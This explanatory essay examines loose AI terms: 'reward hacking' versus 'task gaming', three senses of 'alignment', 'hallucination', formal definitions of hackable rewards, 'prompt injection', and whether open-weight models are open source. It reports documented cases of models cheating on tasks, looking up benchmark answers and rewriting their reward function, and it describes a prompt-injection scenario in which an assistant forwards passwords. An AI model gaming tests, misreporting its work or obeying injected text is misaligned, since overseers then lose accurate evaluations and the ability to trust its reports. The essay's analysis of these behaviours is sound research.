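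Cheating without a bad reward is harder to demonstrate, because few outsiders know what a company rewarded. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* cites two experiments that produced it. In one, a model gamed tasks more often after researchers trained it on documents that merely described reward hacking. In the other, a model learned to game coding tasks even though the training labels for every outcome were correct. The essay also mentions speculation that sound training may teach a model to persist, which then leads it to cheat when a task is too hard.

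The essay gives two reasons not to call these bad rewards too, even though any training process favours some outputs over others. Doing so would make "misspecified reward" cover the cause of every unwanted behaviour, and nobody normally calls reading documents a reward.

Developers need to know the cause because different causes need different remedies. If a faulty reward taught the model to cheat, they can fix the reward. METR suggests monitoring for cheating during training and closing the loopholes it reveals in the scoring, instead of punishing the model. A punished model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. For the goblins, the equivalent fix would be to stop giving extra reward for mentions of creatures. OpenAI also tried an easier remedy. Willison (2026) quotes an instruction in the standing prompt of its coding tool Codex that tells GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, trolls,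 pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. This may keep goblins out of the answers, but it doesn't remove the habit from the model.

Repairing the reward won't help if the cheating came from something else. In that case, the essay suggests working on the model's disposition, for example by making it more willing to admit that it has failed at a task. Asking the model not to cheat seems to be a weak remedy. METR ran o3 20 times on one task with each of several prompts. According to figures MIRI reproduces, o3 cheated in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt and in 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The difference is three runs, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that asking helped.

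People who run tests can also change the test itself, leaving the reward and the model as they are. NIST defines cheating on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood the rules. In both cases, the score no longer measures the skill. NIST reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 percent. Blocking the site made the test more accurate but did not change the models' tendency to look up answers.

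### Turner and the claim about reward

The researcher Alex Turner nearly withdrew a claim because of this word. In his 2022 essay "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he had argued that reinforcement learning will not normally produce systems whose main aim is reward. He sees reward as strengthening whatever thinking led to it. A system rewarded for getting out of mazes might end up aiming for exits, or for green doors if the exits were always green, rather than reward.

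When reports of reward hacking multiplied, people asked Turner whether this had proved him wrong. He almost agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his essay's predictions had failed, before he remembered that the essay had not been about this behaviour. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programmer's tests has found an unintended way to pass them, but it need not care about the number that a training process would assign to its work. Turner blames the word "reward" for the confusion. He thinks hardly anyone would have seen a conflict with his essay if everyone had complained that models were gaming specifications instead.

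Turner then looked for evidence that did bear on the claim. In the 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of increasingly serious forms of gaming and finally gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Anthropic's researchers emphasized that it happened at all, since they had never trained the model to do it.

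Even a count of zero would have supported only part of Turner's claim. A system could pursue reward by rewriting its reward function, but it could also do so by choosing whatever it expects to score well, and Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable test for that motive. He also considers reward-seeking systems more likely than he did in 2022. One of his arguments then was that a system would form its goals before it learned what reward was, but language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

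A reader who replied to Turner doubted that his distinction between tampering with a reward mechanism and gaming a specification was a natural one. The reader's example was a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. This looks like tampering, because the timer produces the number the model is supposed to reduce, but it also fits Turner's idea of gaming a specification. Another reader answered that the timer is outside the reward function because it only supplies information to it, much as a camera would, but agreed that there would probably be edge cases.

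His answer settles the example, but it also means that the model's trick might become reward tampering if an engineer moved the timing code into the same file as the scoring code, even though the model had done nothing different. The objection shows that the boundary is unclear, but it doesn't justify the inference that Turner nearly made, which depended on treating a clear case of hard-coding answers to tests as a clear case of wanting reward for its own sake. People can tell those two apart without deciding how to classify the timer example.

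### Three concepts of alignment

"Alignment" has spread further than "reward hacking", and the groups that use it want different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask of any use of the word what should be aligned and with what. They find three main pairs of answers in the research literature.

| Concept | Thing to align | Standard | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | A model invents a source |
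| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people really use them | Some outside moral or social standard | A recommender system wins clicks and polarises its users |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, very capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in work on AI takeover, and academics and companies adopted it over the following years. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers described language models as "not aligned with their users" because the models could produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text. In this newer sense, a model can be badly aligned because it writes dull summaries, a fault that would have been of little concern to the people who coined the phrase.

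Jha and colleagues argue that work that serves one kind of alignment can set back another. Someone concerned with misinformation will welcome a method that makes models hallucinate less, but someone concerned with takeover may object that a more accurate model is also more competent, and so better able to deceive the people overseeing it. Another of their examples is training a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. The reasoning then looks the way developers want, but the model may have learned to hide its intentions.

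The example about written reasoning is the more convincing of the two because it involves a specific loss. Overseers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and this training could make the reasoning useless for that. The argument about hallucination is too broad. By the same logic, any improvement in competence, even in arithmetic, sets back takeover avoidance, and the conflict is then between safety and progress in general.

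Jha and colleagues acknowledge that both conflicts have so far been argued for but not measured, and they propose studying how often methods that reduce hallucination also improve the abilities a model would need for scheming. They also discuss the objection that the three goals rarely conflict in practice. They accept that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serves more than one goal, but say they have found no published argument that the goals are broadly complementary. That is a fair reply, but a handful of possible conflicts does not show that conflict is common.

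Using the word "alignment" for several different properties can hide the trade-offs between them from people who were not involved in the decision. A manager who reads that a technique "improves alignment" may not think to ask which kind it improved, or what happened to the others. A better vocabulary would not remove these trade-offs, because the word did not create them. A company that makes its model more accurate faces the same trade-off whether it calls the result "better aligned" or "more accurate".

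### Jingle, jangle and "hallucination"

Psychologists call these mistakes the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Turner's draft post was an example. The jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, is assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

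AI safety researchers can commit the jangle fallacy too. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about "reward hacking", *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) called much the same problem "reward gaming", and Krakovna and colleagues (2020) called it "specification gaming". A newcomer who searches for one of these names could miss work under the other two. The damage was probably small in this case, because Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna contributed to both of the later works and knew the problems were related.

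The jingle fallacy is the greater danger with "hallucination". The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defined the term as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. It called this definition "the most inclusive and standard", but added that definitions varied between tasks such as summarising and translating. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define the term and found no consistent use. They also found several other names for the same failures, so the literature also had a jangle problem. In the same year, Venkit and colleagues examined 103 papers on language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises their results as drifting definitions and a gap between what researchers mean by the word and what users experience.

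In an invented example, a model summarises 100 news articles. Ten summaries add a correct fact that the article didn't contain, three add a false one, and two repeat a mistake from the article. A laboratory that counts claims missing from the article as hallucinations will report a rate of 13 percent. One that counts factual errors will report 5 percent, and only three summaries will appear in both counts. If these rates came from different models, readers would think the second model much more reliable. The definition also affects how well a remedy appears to work. Stopping the model from adding anything would reduce the first rate to zero but leave the second at 2 percent.

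This can mislead even people checking definitions. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) compared its own definition with those in 11 earlier works and classed six as identical, some as different but compatible, and a few as conflicting. The six supposedly identical works define hallucination as content that is nonsensical or *unverifiable*, but one of them, the 2022 survey, uses the phrase *unfaithful to the source*. The ten correct additions in the example above are unfaithful, yet anyone with an encyclopedia could verify them. So at least one of the six matches is not exact, and the word's meaning may be less settled than the count suggests.

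Olteanu and colleagues cite complaints about "unlearning", "model collapse", "generalization" and "mechanistic interpretability" that are similar to those about "hallucination". "Mechanistic interpretability" has competing meanings that come from different research communities.

### Which costs are documented

It is easier to show that researchers use a word in several senses than to show that this has harmed anyone. The best evidence of harm is that it has led researchers to wrong inferences. Turner's case is well described, but it rests on his own report, and he caught the mistake before publishing it.

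In a less obvious case from METR's 2025 post, o3 often tried to read stored answers to some contest questions on one task, although no answers were stored. METR doubted whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating, but it counted these runs as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. METR therefore relied partly on a theory about the cause when deciding what to count. Citing the count as evidence for that theory would be partly circular. METR disclosed its decision, so a careful reader can allow for it.

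The inference in METR's footnote is also open to question. METR took cheating on its tests as evidence that the model had been rewarded for cheating in training. In a comment, the person who wrote *Confusion around the term reward hacking* welcomed the footnote but did not think METR's results fully supported this, since other causes could produce the same behaviour. METR may well be right, and reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause. But calling the behaviour "reward hacking" makes it easy to forget that the model's being rewarded for cheating in training is still a hypothesis.

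The evidence that drifting terms prevent researchers from combining their results is weaker. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts such as bias and ideology using embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. All 17 defined their concept at least in part, but only one fully checked its measure against an independent measure of the same thing. Twelve did so partly and four not at all. Two papers that both report "bias" may therefore be measuring different things, and anyone who averaged their results would get a number with no clear meaning. The review calls this the jangle fallacy, citing Kelley, although by the usual definitions it is the jingle fallacy. It argues only that results "can plausibly" fail to match, and does not identify a case where someone combined two papers' results and got a wrong answer.

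*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further on similar evidence. It cites the contested and missing definitions that Bean and colleagues found, and concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because there is little evidence that they are valid. The problems with definitions alone don't support that conclusion. A benchmark with a contested definition can be very useful to readers who know which definition it uses, although a missing definition is harder to excuse.

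Misread policy advice is the least documented of these harms. Jha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" and calls for suitable evaluation methods but does not specify which kind of alignment auditors should examine. An auditor might test a model for demographic bias when the concern was that it could copy itself onto other computers, or the reverse. Jha and colleagues present this as a risk and describe no actual case. The risk may be smaller than they fear, because the recital that mentions alignment with human intent separately lists self-replicating models and models that cause harmful bias.

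### The case for tolerating loose terms

Loose terms also have benefits that an audit of definitions would not reveal. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how a zoology museum in Berkeley got professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators to work together in the early twentieth century. These groups never agreed on what the work was for, but they cooperated through things that each could use in its own way, such as specimens and maps of California, which Star and Griesemer called "boundary objects". The word "alignment" can work the same way, letting researchers who disagree about AI takeover attend the same workshop and share a method for filtering training data.

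"Reward hacking" was a deliberately broad term from the start. Amodei and colleagues expected some readers to see its instances as unrelated mistakes by individual designers, but they thought it more fruitful to look for general causes. They grouped a robot that closes its eyes with an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, making them even more popular. They also included a circuit that artificial evolution was supposed to turn into a clock but instead turned into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. A strict definition might have left such cases in separate fields, with nobody looking for remedies that worked for all of them.

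Defining a term precisely early on can also put its boundary in the wrong place. When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he wanted it to imply no hypothesis about what a gene was. Many biologists later assumed that genes were made of protein, and experiments did not point to DNA until the 1940s. If Johannsen had written protein into the definition, geneticists would have had to change it to accept that genes were made of DNA.

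Something similar could happen with the two senses of "reward hacking". Suppose a future model comes to want reward for its own sake. It would treat training as a task and reward as the score, so exploiting a faulty reward would be much the same as cheating on a test. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* accepts this. If such models are on the way, researchers who insist on two terms now may be dividing something they will later want to treat as one. The essay replies that nobody has yet observed such a model, and that using a single term assumes one will appear. Separate terms keep that question open. This seems right, and it reverses Johannsen's example, because here the loose term contains the hypothesis.

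Any definition will remain somewhat loose. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego block on a spectrum with Move 37, which surprised human experts when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody had expected either solution, but people admired Move 37 and regarded the flipped block as a failure because of what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. Although Olteanu and colleagues want clearer concepts, they criticise researchers who fail to recognise that some concepts are inherently fuzzy.

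How precisely a term needs to be defined depends on how it is used. At a workshop on reward hacking, little is lost if half the speakers mean behaviour in training and the other half mean behaviour on tests, since they can discover the difference by listening to one another. But if a company announces that it has halved reward hacking in its latest model, its customers need to know whether it fixed the training reward, made the model more honest, or only blocked the website that contained the test answers.

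## Refining an old term or coining a new one

A company announcing that it has halved "reward hacking" in its models can make the claim clearer by defining the term more strictly or by replacing it with a new one. Rudolf Carnap described the first method, which he called explication, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), and most later work on the subject starts from his account.

### Carnap's method

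Carnap began by making the old concept as clear as possible with informal explanations and examples. Someone explicating "true" might say she means it as in "a true statement", not as in "a true democracy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* describes a fuller list of preparations, drawn up by the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert in 1771, which covers a word's ambiguities, synonyms, neighbouring concepts, purposes and history of use. For "reward hacking", such a search would reveal two meanings, faults in training and cheating on tasks, and synonyms such as "specification gaming".

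The next step is to state rules for using the new concept, ideally as a definition. Carnap judged the result by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it where that matters, and its rules should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. It should also be simple, but he used simplicity mainly to choose between proposals that did about equally well on the other criteria. All four are matters of degree. Because the old concept is inexact, no exact concept can match it perfectly, and several explications of the same word may be acceptable.

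One of Carnap's standard examples is "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, and it works well for fishmongers. Biologists replaced it for their own purposes with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis* and which means roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This concept excludes whales, so biologists can make many more generalizations that hold for every animal it covers, such as that they have gills.

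Whales were clear cases of "fish" in the everyday sense, but *piscis* excludes them, so an explication can reclassify clear cases as well as borderline ones. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, adds that *piscis* would be an improvement even if it were just as vague as "fish", because it is more fruitful. He therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one, whereas Carnap required it to be more exact.

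Exactness matters more in Carnap's other example, the replacement of "warm" and "cold" by temperature. A thermometer can show that one bath is 0.04°F warmer than another, a difference nobody could feel, and physicists can state laws that relate a gas's temperature to its pressure. People still call a bath warm, because temperature replaced the old words only where people needed to measure.

Similarity and fruitfulness are often hard to combine, because a concept may have to depart from ordinary use to support many new laws, and it may then no longer be what people were asking about.

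### The objection that explication changes the subject

The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson argued against Carnap in 1963 that laying down rules for exact scientific concepts is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Suppose a person puts one hand in ice and the other in hot water, then puts both into the same bowl of water. The water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, and she wonders which it really is. A thermometer gives a single reading, but her puzzle was about the word people use for what they feel.

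Carnap replied that the new concept only has to serve the same purpose as the old one. De Benedetto (2023) takes this to mean that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task. Brun develops the same idea with an example from botany, in which bananas and aubergines are berries but strawberries and blackberries are not. A cook who asked for berries and received an aubergine could fairly complain that the botanist had changed the subject, but another botanist could not. Brun concedes that Strawson is right about projects that aim to understand the old concept itself.

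A refined term can serve its purpose while keeping surprisingly little of its old meaning. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the example of the ordered pair, written (x, y). Mathematicians need it to meet one condition, that (x, y) = (z, w) only if x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Few people would have guessed that a pair was a set of that kind, but the definition meets the condition, so mathematicians can use it.

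Strawson also argued that people can judge a new concept only by relating it to the old one, which requires a good grasp of the old one. That grasp can be good enough without being exact, so there can still be a reason to replace the old concept. For example, testers can agree that a model cheated when it read the answer key, even if none of them could define cheating.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

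In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) offered what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Their work can easily be read as an explication in Carnap's sense, though they don't mention him. They start from familiar stories, such as a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course, and replace the loose idea behind them with a formula.

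They compare two reward functions. The true reward, R₁, measures what the designer wants, and the proxy, R₂, is the reward that the system is trained to maximise. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and its return J(π) is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

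J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
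|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the upper policy to the lower one raises the proxy return and halves the true return, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy instead rewards both the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, improving the proxy never leaves the owner worse off, provided that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Any such improvement gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most one.

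That proviso is essential, because the improved proxy is hackable if the robot can also act at random. One policy is to clean only the kitchen every day, which has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Another is to roll a die each morning, clean the whole house on a six and otherwise do nothing. Its average proxy return is 2/6, or about 0.33, and its average true return is 3/6, or 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true return.

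The same argument works for almost any proxy. In the simplest version of their proof, Skalse and colleagues mix the best policy and the worst one, here cleaning everything and cleaning nothing, in different proportions. The true reward gives cleaning only the kitchen the same score as a mixture that cleans everything a third of the time, while the proxy gives it the same score as never cleaning. A mixture halfway between these, which cleans everything a sixth of the time, therefore scores higher than the kitchen policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The argument fails only if every policy matches the same mixture under both reward functions, in which case both rank all policies identically.

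If every policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem allows both.) Limiting the robot to nearly deterministic policies, or to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, doesn't help. But if the list of policies is finite, as when the robot never acts at random, and the policies differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

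Finding a safe proxy can still be difficult. If the true values of the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, an owner can safely use a proxy that values them equally. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it favours cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen.

### How well the definition does

The definition of Skalse and colleagues is exact and simple. It consists of two inequalities, and someone who knows the environment, the available policies and both reward functions has everything needed to apply it. But nobody can write down the true reward for most of what people ask of a language model, such as a helpful essay, so people can seldom compute whether the definition applies to these systems.

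Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability only partly meets Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. It has already supported several theorems, as Carnap wanted, and these give designers reason not to trust a proxy merely because it looks like a simplified version of what they want. But the main theorem implies that nearly every proxy is hackable, so the term does little to distinguish one proxy from another. Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition "arguably too strict". It treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, although a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

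Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, responded with a rival definition. They considered only proxies that are correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, so that training a robot on the exact opposite of its owner's wishes would not count as reward hacking. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy:

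J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

Suppose the reference robot cleans each room half the time, for a true return of 1.5. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy gets a true return of at least 2, so that proxy isn't hackable under the rival definition. A robot that maximises the attic-only proxy can clean only the attic and get a true return of 1, so that proxy is hackable under both definitions.

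The rival definition separates good proxies from bad ones more usefully, and other researchers have used it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a reward function repaired by its method is not hackable. Under the stricter definition, unless a comparable proof limited the available policies, it would have had to show that the repaired reward was either useless or a perfect substitute for the true one. The drawback of the rival definition is that whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference robot cleaned every room, even the attic-and-bedroom proxy could be hackable.

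Both definitions do worst on similarity to existing usage. They fit the boat race and other cases from training, but by 2025 people also used "reward hacking" for things that models did on tasks described in a prompt. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives several examples. In one, METR asked models to speed up a program that fine-tunes another model. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview made the program copy an existing model and add random noise to imitate fine-tuning. In another, from a dataset of "reward hacks", a user asks for a haiku and says it will be judged on its syllables and its number of nature words. The model's first line is the word "tree" five times.

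One could stretch the formula to cover these cases by treating the user's stated scoring rule as the proxy, since the two inequalities don't mention training, but the result would describe only the scoring rule. It would show that someone could game a count of nature words, which is obvious, but not whether this model had done so. People in 2025 usually wanted to classify the model's act, or even its character. "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels" is an extreme case. Every training label in its coding experiment was correct, so there was no faulty measure of outcomes to exploit, yet the title calls the resulting model a reward hacker.

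The formal definition therefore lets an engineer work out whether a proxy is safe to optimise, but it changes the subject for a tester who wants to know whether a model cheated. The name was also unsettled, since the version presented at the NeurIPS conference is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* but its abstract still defines "reward hacking".

### Splitting the term

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes keeping "reward hacking" for exploiting a faulty reward in training, which is closer to the existing definitions, and calling cheating on a task given in a prompt "task gaming". The essay also fills a gap in those definitions by treating reward hacking as a property of three things together: the model, the reward function that trained it, and the reward its developers intended. The term can therefore apply to one model and not to another.

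Carnap would have asked what people can do with the new pair of concepts. The essay's best answer suggests that an AI research model with a subtle tendency to game tasks might do honest work on making AI more capable but poor work on making it safe, because success in safety research is harder to measure. Such a model might report that a new method had improved another model's behaviour and ignore signs that the other model had detected that it was being tested. This would be dangerous whether or not a faulty reward had caused the tendency. The idea is speculative but testable, and researchers need a term for the behaviour that doesn't presuppose a cause.

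The essay also describes a paper that introduced "specification gaming" with examples from training, then demonstrated it with language models cheating at chess. The researchers made no claim about how those models had been trained, but a reader could easily think they had. Separate terms would have prevented the misunderstanding.

However, under the proposal, many people would have to give up a use of "reward hacking" that they already find natural. One reader replied that he might adopt the new term but had also seen people say "cheating", which METR and NIST already use for much the same thing. "Cheating" needs no explanation, but it suggests that the model knew it was breaking a rule, which testers often can't establish.

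### New concepts and new words

Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, separates two choices involved in refining or coining a term. The first is whether to repair an existing concept or build a new one. He compares this with civil engineering, in which people both repair old bridges and build new ones. The second is whether to use an old word or a new one for the result. The IAU revised the concept of a planet but kept the word. The philosopher Ned Block thought "consciousness" mixed several things together and named one of them "access consciousness". Miranda Fricker's "epistemic injustice", for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge, was a new concept with a new name and wasn't meant to replace anything.

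Chalmers thinks building new concepts is often more useful for theory than refining old ones, because an old concept that does one job badly may do another well. Biologists used *piscis*, for example, while other people kept using "fish". A new word also answers Strawson's objection that refining a concept changes the subject, because the person proposing the word can admit the change and explain why the new subject is interesting.

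Chalmers says the choice between redefining an old word and coining a new one matters because actual readers have associations and old words have established roles. For an ideally rational reader, the choice would make no difference to theory, since a new word can express anything a redefined one can. His example of a word with an established role is "marriage". A government could have given same-sex couples a new status called "civil union", but that word would have lacked the legal roles and social standing of "marriage", so extending the old word achieved more. Chalmers and Andy Clark faced a similar choice in their paper on the extended mind, which describes a man who keeps his memories in a notebook. They could have said that he "e-believes" what he has written there, but they said that he believes it, partly because belief has a central role in how people explain one another's actions.

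The disadvantage of redefining an old word is that people keep using its other meanings. Chalmers thinks it is extremely difficult to change how a word is used unless one is very powerful, very lucky or part of a small community. A new word may be somewhat easier to establish, but he reports that his own attempts to get others to use a word his way have failed much more often than succeeded.

Chalmers also suggests an easier method, adding subscripts to the old word, like the numbers in "search engine-1" and "search engine-2". Two researchers who disagree about whether a model reward hacked can say that it reward hacked₁ if it exploited the reward that trained it, and reward hacked₂ if it cheated on the task it was given. Both sides can then keep the word. Subscripts are much less suitable for a newspaper or a statute, because readers forget which number is which. A prefix such as Block's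 "access" makes the same kind of distinction and is easier to remember.

### How coined terms have fared

The history of AI vocabulary bears out Chalmers's warning about adoption, and it also shows that adoption brings problems of its own.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced "transformative AI" for systems that bring about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition concerns a system's effects, so forecasters could use it without first settling whether a machine was as general as a human mind. However, nobody can apply it with confidence until the effects have begun. The term caught on among people who forecast AI or fund research on its risks, but by 2019 Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone had found that some writers used it for changes on the scale of electricity, others for changes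 on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a few for AI systems that already existed. To distinguish these uses, they proposed calling the most extreme case "radically transformative AI".

"Foundation model" spread much further. A large group of researchers at Stanford introduced it in 2021 for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. "Language model" was too narrow, since some of these systems worked with images, and there was no established alternative. Some colleagues disliked what the word "foundation" implied. Jitendra Malik, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the models castles in the air, with no foundation at all. The name survived the criticism, and California's SB 53 now defines a frontier model as a kind of foundation model. The European Parliament used the term in its 2023 draft of the AI Act, but the final law refers to "general-purpose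 AI models". Because of this jangle problem, companies that operate in both places have to check whether two names for roughly the same systems differ in law.

Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, after other people had demonstrated the attack. He took the name from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for harmless text such as a surname. A program that uses a language model often joins its developer's instructions to text from somewhere else, and the model may follow instructions hidden in that text. For example, an assistant that summarises email could read a message with instructions to forward the owner's passwords to a stranger.

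Many people now use "prompt injection" for jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own developer's rules. Willison has repeatedly objected to this, because the two attacks can have different victims. A company that doesn't mind if a customer tricks its chatbot into swearing may wrongly conclude that it needn't worry about prompt injection. He suggests that the meaning drifted because people who hear a new term tend to adopt whatever meaning they first guess, and "prompt injection" sounds like putting a bad prompt into a model. He therefore chose a later term, "the lethal trifecta", so that people couldn't guess its meaning and would have to look it up. It refers to an AI system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out.

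His explanation fits the other two cases reasonably well. "Transformative" was already popular in advertising, and readers could guess a weaker meaning than Karnofsky's. "Foundation model" suggests something that others build on, which is close to the definition. But a term can fail even if readers can roughly guess its meaning, as the IAU's "plutoid" did. Few people felt they needed it, because "dwarf planet" already covered nearly everything they wanted to say.

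New terms can also appear faster than people can choose between them. "Reward gaming" and "specification gaming" were already alternatives to "reward hacking", and "task gaming" is another.

### When to refine and when to coin

The choice depends partly on how entrenched the old word is and on who wants to change it. The IAU could redefine "planet" because textbook writers follow it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes restricting "reward hacking" and adopting "task gaming", but its writer has no such authority, and thousands of people use the old term in blog posts, papers and company announcements. People without that authority will usually do better to add a term than to forbid a use. Restricting "reward hacking" is the harder half of the plan, and researchers can adopt "task gaming" even if the restriction fails.

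When a law uses a term, regulators have a strong reason to refine it rather than coin a new one. The Digital Services Act imposes duties on an "online search engine", so the European Commission had to decide whether that term covered ChatGPT. Calling ChatGPT an "answer engine" would not have made those duties apply. Legislators can write a new category into a new law, but courts and companies then have to learn its boundaries with no earlier cases to guide them.

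Coining a new term works better for datasets. If editors change what an existing label covers, they can't compare entries from before and after the change unless they reclassify the old ones. The editors of the AI Incident Database avoided most of this problem by adding "issue" and "variant" instead of changing what "incident" covered. Similarly, a laboratory that has counted "hallucinations" for three years as claims missing from the source could start a separate count of factual errors under another name, without changing what its old figures mean.

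A new word is also better when the old one has misleading associations, since a definition in a footnote rarely removes them. The word "reward" led Alex Turner towards conceding a claim that the evidence didn't address. A stricter definition might not have stopped him, because he already knew what reward was. People began to say "open-weight" because "open source" suggested that a company had released more than it had. But a new word has associations too, so it is worth asking a few outsiders what they think it means before publishing it.

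These considerations support using "reward hacking" in proofs, where a writer can state which formal definition she means, and another term for cheating on tests. They give no strong reason to prefer "task gaming" to "cheating", as long as a writer who uses "cheating" says whether she is claiming that the model understood the rules. A company can often manage without either term. Its customers will know which behaviour it halved if it reports that its new model read the hidden answers in 2 percent of coding tests, down from 4 percent, and that the company doesn't know whether a faulty reward caused this.

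## Whether open-weight models are open source

Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models (the parameters that training adjusts) and calls the models open source. Many programmers say they aren't. Both sides can read the same licence and download the same files, so little of the disagreement comes from missing facts.

People first applied "open source" to ordinary software. A programmer writes source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a file that a computer can run but people mostly can't read. The program is open source if its source code is available and anyone may use, study, change and share it. A language model has no single part that corresponds to source code, which is the file people both study and change. Its weights resemble source code because developers can change the model by fine-tuning them, without the original training data. They also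 resemble a compiled program, because a computer produced them from something else and nobody can read them.

### What the old definition settles

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained the Open Source Definition since 1998. The definition requires source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". According to FOSS Force, a licence must meet the definition and win the approval of OSI's board before it counts as open source. Because OSI judges licences rather than programs, a developer can use an approved licence without asking OSI about each new program.

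This practice settles the case of Llama quickly. The Verge's *Open source initiative definition artificial intelligence meta llama* (2024) reports that Llama's licence restricts commercial use in applications with more than 700 million users. The 1998 definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so even an ordinary program under that licence would fail it, and Llama can be ruled out without deciding whether weights are source code.

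Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, is harder to classify than Llama. Mistral released the model's weights under Apache 2.0, a licence OSI approved long ago, but not the training data. In its earlier approvals, OSI assumed that the source code would come with the licence. Under the reason model, the missing data is a new factor, so those approvals don't bind anyone classifying Mixtral.

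### Who wrote the new definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began consulting people about AI in 2022. It first planned to finish in 2025, but OSI reports that its partners feared EU regulators would write their own definition first, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also wanted support from developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI, and real examples of systems that qualified. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI defended the hurry by saying that more than two decades had passed between the GNU Manifesto, a founding text of the free software movement, and the Open Source Definition, although the gap was 13 years, from 1985 to 1998.

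In early 2024, four working groups with a total of 32 members studied the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and the computer vision software library OpenCV. The Llama 2 group had eight members, two of them from Meta. Members received a list of components and voted on whether people needed each one to use, study, modify or share the system.

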